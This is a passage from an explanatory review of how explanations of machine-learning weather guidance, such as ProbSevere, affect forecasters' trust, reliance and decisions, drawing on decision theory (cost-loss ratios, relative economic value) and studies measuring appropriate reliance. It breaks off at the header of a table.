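# How explanations of model forecasts affect experts' trust, reliance and decisions

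## Forecasters, model guidance and explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods for showing people why a predictive model produced a given output, or when they can depend on it. Developers increasingly give such explanations to experts who have to act quickly on a prediction, such as a meteorologist deciding whether to warn a town about a storm or a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The hope is that experts who see some of the basis for a prediction will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Explanations could easily fail to change experts' behaviour in this way. An expert may like an explanation but do exactly what she would have done without it, or she may change her mind because of it and make a worse decision.

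Forecasters make a good test of the claim because they issue many predictions, can check most of them against the weather within hours or days, and have worked with imperfect models for decades. They call what they consult "guidance". *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for any predictive model, whether physical, statistical or AI, and for any other tool that helps a forecaster decide on a forecast.

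### One storm over Illinois

*The impact of satellite inputs in ProbSevere v3*, from CIMSS, a satellite-meteorology institute at the University of Wisconsin, follows a storm that hit Canton, in central Illinois, one March afternoon. It was one of several that grew quickly there as a strong low-pressure system drew in moist air. In the United States, a forecaster in one of the National Weather Service's 122 local offices decides whether to warn for such a storm. To issue a warning, the forecaster outlines the storm's likely track on a map, and the warning covers the people inside the outline.

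Radar provides the most direct evidence. The national network produces a full three-dimensional scan every four to six minutes, which forecasters use to judge how tall and dense the storm is and whether it rotates.

Physical models simulate the atmosphere from equations. The most detailed ones can simulate individual storms, but they do not predict hail or tornadoes directly, according to *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026). Forecasters have to use proxies instead. For tornadoes, they use updraft helicity, a measure of rotation in rising air, and for hail, the radar echo that the simulated storm would produce. They then apply a rule of thumb to judge whether the value is high enough to indicate a hazard.

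Machine-learning tools can estimate the probability of the hazard itself rather than a stand-in for it. One of them, ProbSevere, combines radar, satellite, lightning and physical-model data to estimate the chance that a particular storm will produce severe weather in the next hour. CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) defines severe weather as hail at least an inch across, gusts of at least 58 mph, or a tornado. The probabilities update every two minutes (CIMSS, 2025) and appear on the forecaster's screen as coloured outlines around each storm. Hovering over an outline shows the exact numbers and some of the inputs. Weather Service forecasters have used ProbSevere since 2016, and its third version became operational in August 2025 (CIMSS, *ProbSevere v3*).

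At 1:18 p.m. local time, ProbSevere version 3 gave the Canton storm a 30% chance of producing severe weather. Radar and lightning data gave little support for that estimate, and version 2 did not respond to the storm's growth. Shortly afterwards, a burst of lightning raised version 3's estimate to about 40%. Damaging wind arrived around 2:00, and the first tornado report came in at 2:30.

A forecaster who warned at 1:20 would have given people about 40 minutes' warning before the wind arrived. Waiting for a clearer radar signal would have shortened that time but lowered the risk of a false alarm. On a busy afternoon, the same forecaster may have to assess several storms at once, each with numbers that change faster than new radar scans arrive.

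Missed tornadoes and false alarms both do harm. A miss leaves people in cars and mobile homes with no notice, and a bad outbreak kills quickly. IDA, a research institute that evaluated tornado warnings for the US government, counts 23 deaths from a March 2025 outbreak of more than 115 tornadoes with damaging winds and large hail. A false alarm wastes people's time. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, cites an estimate that the hours Americans spend sheltering from tornadoes are worth $1.3–2.6 billion a year, and notes that a tornado follows only about 30% of tornado warnings. False alarms may also lead to deaths later. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, an analysis of casualties from 1986 to 2004, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. Other research on whether false alarms make people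 stop heeding warnings has given mixed results.

The Weather Service's own targets show how much error it tolerates. As Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) set them out in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, warnings should cover at least 72% of the average tornado's time on the ground, give at least 13 minutes' notice on average, and turn out false no more than 71% of the time. So an office whose warnings come to nothing seven times in ten is on target. After the deadly spring of 2011 the false alarm ratio improved slightly, but more tornadoes struck without a warning and lead times shrank. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, though they cite research suggesting that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning. Moving a threshold swaps one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, forecasters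 need better information or better use of the information they have, and explanations are supposed to help with the second. (Decision theory offers a formal way to put a value on that help.)

### Why a learned forecast is hard to check

A forecaster who doubts a physical model can look at the storm it simulated and judge whether such a storm makes sense. The 30% for Canton came with no simulated storm. ProbSevere version 3 consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no rules, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. No single rule means much, and there are too many to add up by eye. In *ProbSevere*, its developers, Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff (2022), listed "more of a 'black box'" among the new version's drawbacks and better performance as an advantage. Their model for all severe hazards took 22 inputs, one of which was the output of a neural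 network that processes satellite images.

A machine-learning model can also take the output of other machine-learning models as its input. The University of Oklahoma's *AI-MLP (AI-Machine Learning Probabilities)*, for example, computes severe-storm probabilities from the output of global AI weather models. The university tells visitors not to use these forecasts for decisions.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that opacity is arguably a feature of any sufficiently complex model, including physical ones. That seems right, and few forecasters could trace a physical model's output through its code either. But they have decades of experience with how physical models go wrong, and some of that experience does not carry over to AI models. Many early AI weather models learned by minimising squared error. Under that measure, a sharp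 feature forecast in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the feature occurred and once where it was forecast, so a blurred forecast scores better. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, a comparison of physical, AI and hybrid models, find the AI forecasts highly accurate out to ten days but unphysically smooth. Developers have reduced such faults in newer models, but forecast evaluators are now designing tests for qualities that people had taken for granted in physical models, perhaps without justification.

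There is also a difficulty that has nothing to do with AI. No single storm can show that a 30% forecast was wrong.

Developers can avoid this opacity by building a model simple enough for people to understand. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a model for overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that rise above the top of a thunderstorm and often accompany severe weather. The model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate contribution from each feature of the satellite image, and a person can inspect and edit those contributions. Most guidance does not come from models like this, so developers have to explain it after the fact.

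### The explanations on offer

A forecaster can check how the model has performed in similar situations. Cintineo and colleagues compared the two versions of ProbSevere on storms from 2021 and found that the new one had improved most where wind shear was moderate and the energy available to storms was low to moderate. The quick guide also lists some known weaknesses. ProbSevere often gives low probabilities to shallow storms with little lightning, and it has trouble tracking individual storms in squall lines, which can distort the trend in the probabilities. Forecasters can use this information to judge how seriously to take a probability of 30%, though it doesn't explain why the model gave that figure to a particular storm.

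*Feature attribution* methods score each input by its contribution to a prediction. For the Canton storm at 1:18 p.m., the five most important inputs were the rate at which temperature fell with height near the ground, the low-level wind, the wind shear, the lightning rate and the speed at which the cloud was growing on satellite. CIMSS found these contributions with SHAP, which divides the difference between a baseline prediction and the actual prediction among the inputs.

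CIMSS also tested the growth rate more directly by setting it to zero. The probability fell from 30% to 14%, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 2.6. The input ranked fifth therefore accounted for about half of the forecast probability. SHAP divides the model's actual prediction among its inputs, whereas the zeroing test gives the prediction the model would have made for an otherwise identical storm that was not growing.

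When the input is a map, the attribution is also a map. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) explain a humidity forecast for Zurich by the AI weather model Aurora. Their heatmap gives a positive score to temperatures southeast of the city and a negative score to a region near Lyon. A second attribution method picked out similar regions, and areas upwind of Zurich became more important at longer lead times. The researchers caution that visual agreement is not enough to establish a physical mechanism, even though these patterns make meteorological sense.

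Higgs and colleagues give a good reason for the caution. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a textbook example of chaos with three equations. Because the equations are known, they could work out the physically correct explanations and compare the network's explanations with them. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, but its explanations could be furthest from the physics where its forecasts were best. A good forecast record therefore does not guarantee that the heatmaps are physically correct.

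*Calibrated confidence.* A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 30% of the storms to which it gives a 30% chance of turning severe should do so. ProbSevere version 2 gave probabilities that were too high because it used a naïve Bayesian classifier, which treats every input as independent evidence. The radar echo and lightning tend to increase together when an updraft strengthens, so the classifier in effect counted the same evidence twice.

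Version 3 corrected much of this, but its best warning threshold was lower. Cintineo and colleagues scored both versions by the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. Version 2 scored highest at thresholds of 60–80%, and version 3 at 40–60%. A forecaster who had learned to act at 70% on the old version would wait too long on the new one unless she was told about the change.

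Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every storm the long-run average would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help forecasters tell storms apart. A model can also be calibrated over the whole country and still give forecasts that are too low for one type of storm.

*Similar past cases* show the forecaster earlier storms, what the model forecast for them and what happened. In one case from the ProbSevere developers, version 2 gave a storm a 65% probability of severe weather and version 3 gave it 23%, two minutes before the local office issued a warning. No reports of severe weather followed. A case like this is vivid and quick to understand, but its usefulness depends heavily on who chose it and what counts as similar.

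A written explanation can replace the chart. For Canton, it might read, "Severe weather is possible within the hour because the storm is growing quickly in strong wind shear." Software can assemble such a sentence from attribution scores. A language model can also write one from the weather data alone, without using the calculation that produced the 30%, and the reader may not be able to tell which method was used.

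The Canton scores are a local explanation, since they concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. *ProbSevere version 3* (2024), the journal paper on the model, provides a global explanation by analysing which radar, lightning, satellite and physical-model inputs matter most across all storms. The results fit what meteorologists already knew. The local explanation for a given storm may differ from the global one. For example, satellite growth matters most while a storm is developing and less once it matures, but an overall ranking averages across these stages. A forecaster can study a global explanation during training, but she has to read a local one while the storm is moving.

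### Trust and reliance

Suppose a model gives a storm an 80% chance of producing inch-wide hail within the hour. The forecaster's trust is her attitude towards the model, or how dependable she believes it is. Her reliance is what she does with the 80% forecast. She may trust the model but hold off on a warning because the radar shows a weak storm. Or she may have little trust in it but issue a warning because she has three other storms to watch and no time to form her own view. In both cases, predicting her behaviour from a rating of her trust would give the wrong answer.

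A forecaster over-trusts a model if she treats its 80% forecast of hail as near certain when hail has followed only half of such forecasts. She under-trusts it if she treats the forecast as a 50% chance when hail has followed four times in five. Reliance concerns what she does with the forecast. She over-relies on the model if she issues a warning because of its forecast and the forecast is wrong, and she under-relies on it if she sets the forecast aside and hail falls. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and her own judgement when the model is wrong.

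These labels fit yes-or-no advice better than they fit probabilities. When a perfectly calibrated model gives an 80% chance of hail, no hail falls in one case out of five on average, so a forecaster who warns every time is still acting reasonably. Researchers can tell whether she relies on the model too much only by looking at a series of cases, and they have several ways of scoring this.

Developers of explanation tools tend to talk about trust. Tools for looking inside AI weather models multiplied in 2026, after *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found recognisable physical features in the internal activity of GraphCast, a global AI weather model. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) and *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) also looked for such features, while Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026),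 in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, converted a model's intermediate calculations into weather maps. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, call understanding how these models make predictions "vital to build trust" if weather services are to adopt them. Beylich and colleagues describe their own method as only an early step towards trustworthiness, and Koprolin and colleagues have not yet evaluated their heatmaps with weather or climate scientists.

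## What an explanation could be worth: decision theory

The *decision utility* of information is how much more benefit a person's decisions produce with it than without it, minus the time and other resources spent on it. If a forecaster reads an explanation and then issues the warning she was about to issue anyway, the explanation's decision utility is zero, or slightly below zero because reading it took time.

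Meteorologists have long distinguished the usefulness of a forecast from its accuracy. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness. *Consistency* is how closely a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement. A forecaster who believes 40% but publishes 60% to be safe is inconsistent, whatever the weather turns out to be. *Quality* is how closely forecasts match what happens, which is what verification measures. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecasts in their decisions.

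A high-quality forecast can have little value. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization body, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The forecast will almost certainly be right, but hardly anyone needs it. Conversely, a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots will score poorly on most standard measures, yet a forecaster may find it very useful when writing the public forecast. Murphy added that value need not rise steadily with quality if people measure quality too narrowly. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Extreme Weather Bench* that evaluators of AI weather models still often neglect value because many people assume that a high-quality forecast is automatically valuable.

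Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) make much the same complaint about research on explanations in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Researchers tend to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether it is stable when the inputs change slightly, or whether users say they find it clear. The paper proposes instead to value an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision. This requires a decision whose stakes someone can write down, and meteorologists have a very simple one.

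### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a forecaster advises a car factory on whether to move its new cars under cover before a storm. Moving them costs C, whether or not hail falls. If the cars stay outside and hail falls, the factory loses L. In this example, cover protects the cars completely.

Let p be the probability of hail. Moving the cars costs C for certain. Leaving them out costs L with probability p, which averages pL over many such storms. Moving them is therefore the cheaper policy when C is less than pL, or

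$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, credits this model to a 1950 paper by Thompson, though others had worked out something similar for yes-or-no forecasts in 1922. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the probability of the harmful event exceeds 10%. That can feel like overreacting, since most of the time nothing will happen. Palmer and Richardson also count human suffering as a loss, provided someone is willing to put a number on it.

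For a public warning, C is the disruption the warning causes and L is the harm it would prevent. At the Weather Service's limit of 71% false alarms, the average tornado warning is worthwhile only if a correct warning prevents harm at least 3.4 times as great as the disruption each warning causes. That condition seems easy to meet for tornadoes and harder to meet for small hail.

A warning also applies one threshold to everybody, even though a hospital that needs an hour to move patients and a driver who can pull into a garage have different ratios of cost to loss. Wilks objects that a forecaster who issues only a yes or a no is making users' decisions for them. Probabilities are useful to more people. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single AI forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability. For unusually warm conditions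 one day ahead, the single forecast was useful to people with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble to people with ratios between 0.01 and 0.71.

*Relative economic value* puts this usefulness on a common scale. Let E be the mean expense per occasion, counting both the cost of protecting and the losses from unprotected events. Then

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

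E_climate is the expense of someone who knows only how often the event happens, and so always protects or never protects, whichever is cheaper. E_perfect is the expense of someone who protects only when the event is going to happen. The value is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a forecast no better than the long-run frequency, and negative when the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

The working group's website uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts to show how much the value of forecasts depends on the user. Rain fell on 105 days. The forecasts caught 82 of them, missed 23 and gave 38 false alarms, so they were right on 83% of days. For a user who loses 100 units when rain catches her unprepared, the forecasts have a relative value of 0.42 if a day's protection costs 50 units, 0.06 if it costs 10 and −0.83 if it costs 5. The last value is negative because protecting every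 day would cost her 5 units a day, while following the forecasts costs her about 8 a day on average, mostly because of the 23 misses.

Developers of AI weather models now report relative economic value, including in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) and, for extreme rain, in *MW-Nowcast* (2026). *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) points out that this measure covers only yes-or-no decisions about protection with a fixed cost and loss, and does not account for whether users' actual costs match the costs they expected. The paper's own, broader method still assumes that users decide optimally, so neither measure can be used to predict what a hurried forecaster will do.

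The simple model also has only one decision, but a forecaster watching the Canton storm could wait for the next radar scan before choosing. Wilks describes similar problems for builders pouring concrete and growers protecting crops from frost. Analysts solve them by working backwards from the last decision, and the calculations soon become large. A forecaster who can wait may benefit from an explanation that only shows her that another scan is worth having, but she may also lose lead time while reading it.

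### Twenty bad hail forecasts

In an invented case, a model gives each of 100 storms a 30% chance of hail, and hail falls from 30 of them. Protection costs 10 and hail without protection costs 100, so protection is worthwhile when the chance of hail is above a threshold of 10%. The forecaster therefore calls for protection against every storm, at a mean cost of 10 per storm. Someone who knew only the 30% base rate would do the same, so the model's forecasts have a relative economic value of zero, even though they are perfectly calibrated.

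Now the forecaster gets an explanation with each forecast. In 20 cases it reveals that the probability rests on a radar artefact, a false echo that the model mistook for part of a storm. Only 2% of these storms produce hail. The other 80 must then have a hail rate of 37%, since the total is still 30. (The artefact is invented, but at least one real attribution map has highlighted the radar's edge.)

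She now protects against the 80 storms, at a cost of 800. She expects losses of 20 × 0.02 × 100, or 40, from the other 20. The total is 840, so the mean expense falls from 10 to 8.4. With perfect forecasts, she would protect against only the 30 real hailstorms, at a mean expense of 3. The relative economic value is therefore (10 − 8.4) / (10 − 3), or about 0.23.

The same explanation can be worth more, less or nothing to users with other costs:

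| Cost of protecting | Best action without the explanation | Best action with it | Mean expense without | Mean expense with | Relative economic value with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protect against all 100 | Protect against all 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Protect against all 100 | Protect against 80 | 10 | 8.4 | 0.23 |
| 25 | Protect against all 100 | Protect against 80 | 25 | 20.4 | 0.26 |
| 35 | Protect against none | Protect against 80 | 30 | 28.4 | 0.08 |
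| 50 | Protect against none | Protect against none | 30 | 30 | 0 |

When protection costs 1, even a 2% chance of hail justifies it, so the forecaster protects against every storm even after learning which forecasts are bad. When protection costs 50, even a 37% chance is too low to justify it. The explanation only has value at costs between 2 and 37, where it changes the decision for some storms. People tend to forget that it can lead to more protection. At a cost of 35, the forecaster had been ignoring all the forecasts, and the explanation gives her reason to act on 80 of them.

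Few forecasters could state their own C and L, and the stakes may vary from case to case. Doctors, for instance, weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation across all thresholds and taking the worst case. For the hail explanation, the worst case is a value of zero, so a claim that an explanation is valuable should specify for whom.

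Reading explanations also takes attention. If each one takes attention worth 2 units, the forecaster with a protection cost of 10 averages a total expense of 10.4 units per storm, which is worse than having no explanations. She breaks even at 1.6 units per explanation. Most of the waste comes from the 80 explanations that don't change her decision. If software could pick out the 20 suspect forecasts and she read only their explanations, reading would take attention worth 0.4 units per storm on average, and she would keep three-quarters of the benefit.

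### Why an ideal reasoner would not need it

There is an argument that explanations of this kind should be worthless. Suppose the forecaster has the model's prediction and everything that went into it. Software computes the explanation from those same things, so they fully determine it. Her probability of hail must therefore be the same before and after she reads it, so she takes the same action, with the same expected loss.

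Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this with a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information can't make it more valuable to someone who uses it perfectly. Economists call the processed version a "garbling" of the original. The argument also applies to the prediction itself. An ideal reasoner who had all 22 inputs to ProbSevere would need neither its 30% forecast for the Canton storm nor a chart of the reasons for it.

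The ideal reasoner knows how often every combination of inputs has led to hail, works out the exact probability at once and never picks the wrong action. In the invented case, the false echo was already in the radar data, so an ideal forecaster would have spotted it and given those storms a 2% chance of hail without help. The saving of 1.6 units per storm therefore comes from evidence that a real forecaster had on her screen but failed to use.

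ProbSevere's display shows only some of the model's inputs, so she may not have had all of them on her screen. If an attribution chart shows that an input she can't see was unusually high, she learns something new, and the argument no longer applies.

### What real forecasters could gain

Guo and colleagues describe several ways a decision-maker can fall short of the ideal, and an explanation would help with some of them. A forecaster may have only a rough understanding of the evidence. For example, she may have noticed a strong echo on the radar but not its shape or height. Attribution scores may help her understand the evidence more precisely, with less effort than studying the raw data. Another forecaster may understand the evidence but choose badly because she is short of time. She can use an explanation to check quickly whether the model relied on the inputs she would have relied on.

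That check is simple, but forecasters can easily get it wrong. Explanations of Higgs and colleagues' network could make the least physical sense where its forecasts were best, so a forecaster who applied the check there would have rejected good forecasts.

Someone who knows nothing about how the inputs or the model relate to hail has no grounds for judging either the prediction or the explanation. An explanation helps her only if it directly shows how likely the model is to be right. Attribution charts don't do this, so they should help novices least.

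Forecasters also have information that the model lacks. One may have a spotter on the phone, or know that a ridge blocks the radar beam in one corner of the county. Guo and colleagues offer a test for such private knowledge. If the model's inputs and people's own decisions together allow better decisions than the inputs alone, the people knew something that wasn't in the inputs. An explanation can then help a forecaster combine her knowledge with the model's forecast. If it shows that the model relied heavily on radar, and she knows that the beam is blocked, she can discount the forecast. Even a general statement that the model does poorly in squall lines may help. It contains nothing about the current storm, but it may prompt her to return to her own evidence when the model is less reliable.

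An explanation can leave her worse off if she uses it badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that information never has negative value for someone who uses it optimally, since she can always ignore it, but that people misread information and give it too much or too little weight. In the hail case, each artefact she correctly dismisses saves 8 units on average, the 10 for protection less an expected loss of 2, so all 20 save 160. But if the explanations also lead her to dismiss some sound forecasts, each of those mistakes costs an extra 27 units on average, because she saves the 10 for protection and takes on an expected loss of 37. Six such mistakes would cost 162 units, slightly more than the explanations saved.

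### How much of the possible gain people get

Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and their colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, use the ideal reasoner mainly as a benchmark. They calculate how well she would do knowing only the base rate, and how well she would do with all the information available at the time of the decision. The difference is the most that any explanation could add for a person who would otherwise do no better than the base rate allows. In the hail case, if the artefact is the only thing that distinguishes one storm from another, the difference is 1.6 units per storm. A forecaster who makes full use of the explanation gains all 1.6 units, but her relative economic value is only 0.23, because that measure compares her with a perfect forecast and nobody could have known which of the 80 remaining storms would produce hail.

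If she already catches 15 of the 20 artefacts by looking at the radar, the explanation can add only the remaining 0.4 units per storm. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, call this remainder complementary information. Their example is a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. They ask how much better the person's choices could be if she also used the temperature, beyond what her choices already reflect. They reason that any information she used should show up in her decisions.

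Only an experiment can show what people do with an explanation, as distinct from what it could be worth. The experimenter compares the decisions of people who have the explanation with those of people who don't, and may find that the explanation made decisions worse.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* applies all three calculations to two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. On their own, they did little better than chance, which left much room for improvement. Heatmaps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so much of the benefit of the real heatmaps may not have come from which words they highlighted.

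In the other experiment, participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of two. The researchers could have predicted this by first testing some participants without explanations. It seems easy for weather services to take a similar precaution and check whether forecasters' existing decisions leave room for improvement before building an explanation display.

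A medical example in the same paper is less encouraging about the usual explanation methods. The decision was whether to do a biopsy, given a chest X-ray and a model's estimate of heart trouble. Perfect use of the X-rays would have improved the average outcome by about 25% over knowing only the base rate. Neither feature attributions nor similar past cases provided much of that improvement on their own, though the past cases did better, and none of the explanations added much to the human decisions. However, no doctors took part, and the researchers inferred the human decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiology reports.

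Guo, Wu and colleagues also modified SHAP to highlight the inputs that could improve on what people would decide alone. In an online experiment, people who saw the modified scores alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than people who saw ordinary SHAP alone or no explanation. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies the idea to language models, training them to point out useful evidence that a decision-maker has not yet used. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the explanations on the quality of the decisions people make after reading them.

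The same group applied its benchmarks to reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper separates the harm of following a model too often or too seldom from the harm of following it in the wrong cases.

### Can the forecaster check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues more simply that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the model's answer.

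Fok and Weld's best example is a maze. A model predicts that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can either accept the prediction or solve the maze herself. If the model draws the path, she can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. When checking an answer is much easier than finding one, even a poor model can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, working with a model that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the model is right, she can accept those answers and classify the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82%.

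Fok and Weld then went through 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see whether a person and a model together beat both the person alone and the model alone. In 21, the pair did not. In three it did, but it also did so without explanations, when people saw only the model's answer and confidence. The five clear successes were all cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the answer, such as maze solving and trivia questions. However, they made those judgments themselves and could see the results when they did so. Beating both is also a demanding standard, since an explanation could improve a forecaster's warnings without meeting it.

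This theory is hard to apply to weather, because nobody can use a radar image to verify that hail will fall, and even a flawless explanation of a 30% forecast leaves the outcome uncertain. Fok and Weld accept that chance limits what checking can achieve. But an explanation can sometimes expose a fatal flaw. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and its heatmap highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. The false radar echo is the same kind of flaw. Fok and Weld expect such clear cases to be rare, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and someone who notices this may reject a correct answer.

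Guo and colleagues dispute the theory. They argue that being able to check the answer matters only when the explanation directly reveals the truth, and that an explanation can help in other ways, for instance by showing a person that the model is unreliable and that she should rely on her own knowledge. The hail case seems to support them, since the explanation saves money without confirming or ruling out hail from any storm. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Fok and Weld treat checking as a matter of degree, and exposing a flaw is a partial check.

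In both accounts, the forecaster still has to estimate the chance of hail after she finds the flaw. The invented case gave her the 2% hail rate for the artefact storms, but a real attribution map would show her only that the model had relied on a false echo. If she discards the forecast and returns to the 30% base rate, she is still above her 10% threshold and protects as before. She saves money only if her own reading of the storm, made in the time she has left, brings the probability below 10%.

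## How studies measure trust, reliance and workload

Measuring an explanation's decision utility directly requires knowing what forecasters decided with and without it, what weather followed, and how serious the consequences of each kind of error were. This is difficult to do in one study, so researchers usually measure something easier, such as whether people say they trust the model or how often they agree with it. Some of these measures are much more closely related to decisions than others, and a good result on one may be weak evidence of good results on the others.

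### Ratings and intentions

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 online participants work with an AI that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then rate four statements about it on a seven-point scale. One was "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Another was about trusting the AI to keep their best interests in mind, which doesn't suit a review classifier well. Participants' answers to the four statements were highly consistent with each other, which suggests that the questionnaire measures a single attitude, but not that this attitude predicts what people do.

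Developers can use ratings to learn whether forecasters find a display confusing or irrelevant before building it into the forecasters' software. But a forecaster may rate an explanation as very useful even though it only confirmed a warning she had already decided to issue. A trust rating also covers the model as a whole, while she has to decide whether to follow it for each storm. The rating alone doesn't show whether she trusts the model too much.

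In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw explanations adopted more of the AI's correct advice, but average trust was nearly the same with explanations (4.40) as without them (4.45). Measuring only trust would have missed this difference in reliance. Participants who trusted the AI more did follow more of its advice, both right and wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

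People's ratings of their own reliance only partly match their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-rated reliance had a correlation of 0.43 with how often participants followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

A stated intention to use a model is a little closer to a decision. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance", meaning people's willingness to rely on the system for later decisions. The paper rightly distinguishes this from accepting actual recommendations, because a forecaster who says after a quiet test session that she would use an explanation may never open it when she is tracking four storms.

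### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The *agreement fraction* is the share of a person's final decisions that match the model's. A weather service could calculate it from its own records, without a questionnaire or an experiment. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) states the usual inference that a person who follows the advice relies on it. But a forecaster's decision will often match the model's because both are based on the same storm, even if the model didn't influence her. For example, she might have warned Canton without seeing ProbSevere's output.

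To check whether people followed a model's advice or would have given the same answer anyway, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *switch fraction* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the model's answer. This measures the combined influence of the advice and any explanation, so researchers need a comparison group that gets only the advice to isolate the explanation's effect. The switch fraction also doesn't show whether people were right to switch.

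Switching is a yes-or-no matter, but forecasters often deal in probabilities. The *weight of advice* measures how far someone moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of hail at 20%, sees that the model gives 60%, and settles on 30%. She has moved 10 points of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the model, and 1 means that she adopted its number. (The appendix of Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, prints the fraction upside down, which would make her weight 4.)

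The measure is unreliable when an expert's first estimate is close to the model's forecast. If she starts at 20%, the model forecasts 22%, and she moves to 24% for some other reason, her weight is 2. If the model also forecasts 20%, her weight is undefined. The measure also doesn't show whether her decision changed. Moving from 20% to 30% changes her decision if her threshold for acting is 25%, but not if it is 10% or 50%.

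### Two rates for appropriate reliance

None of these measures distinguishes following good advice from following bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that do. The rates exclude cases where the person and the model initially gave the same answer, because those cases don't show which of the two the person relied on. In the remaining cases, the person was wrong and the model right, or the reverse.

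$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct advice adopted after a wrong first answer}}{\text{all correct advice given after a wrong first answer}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice resisted after a right first answer}}{\text{all wrong advice given after a right first answer}}$$

Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. To score well on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach 1 on both, partly because some of a model's errors follow no pattern a person could learn to spot.

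A rise in relative AI reliance is not always an improvement, as an invented example shows. A forecaster and a model each predict whether 100 storms will produce hail. Both are right about 50 storms and both are wrong about 10. Only the model is right about 30, and only the forecaster is right about the last 10. She keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it. Without an explanation, her relative AI reliance is 0.5 and her relative self-reliance is 0.7. With an explanation, they are 0.8 and 0.4. In the right-hand half of the table, her rates are the same, but only the model is right about 10 storms and only the forecaster is right about 30, so the model is the less accurate of the two.

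| Who was right at first | Strong model: storms | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Weak model: storms | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
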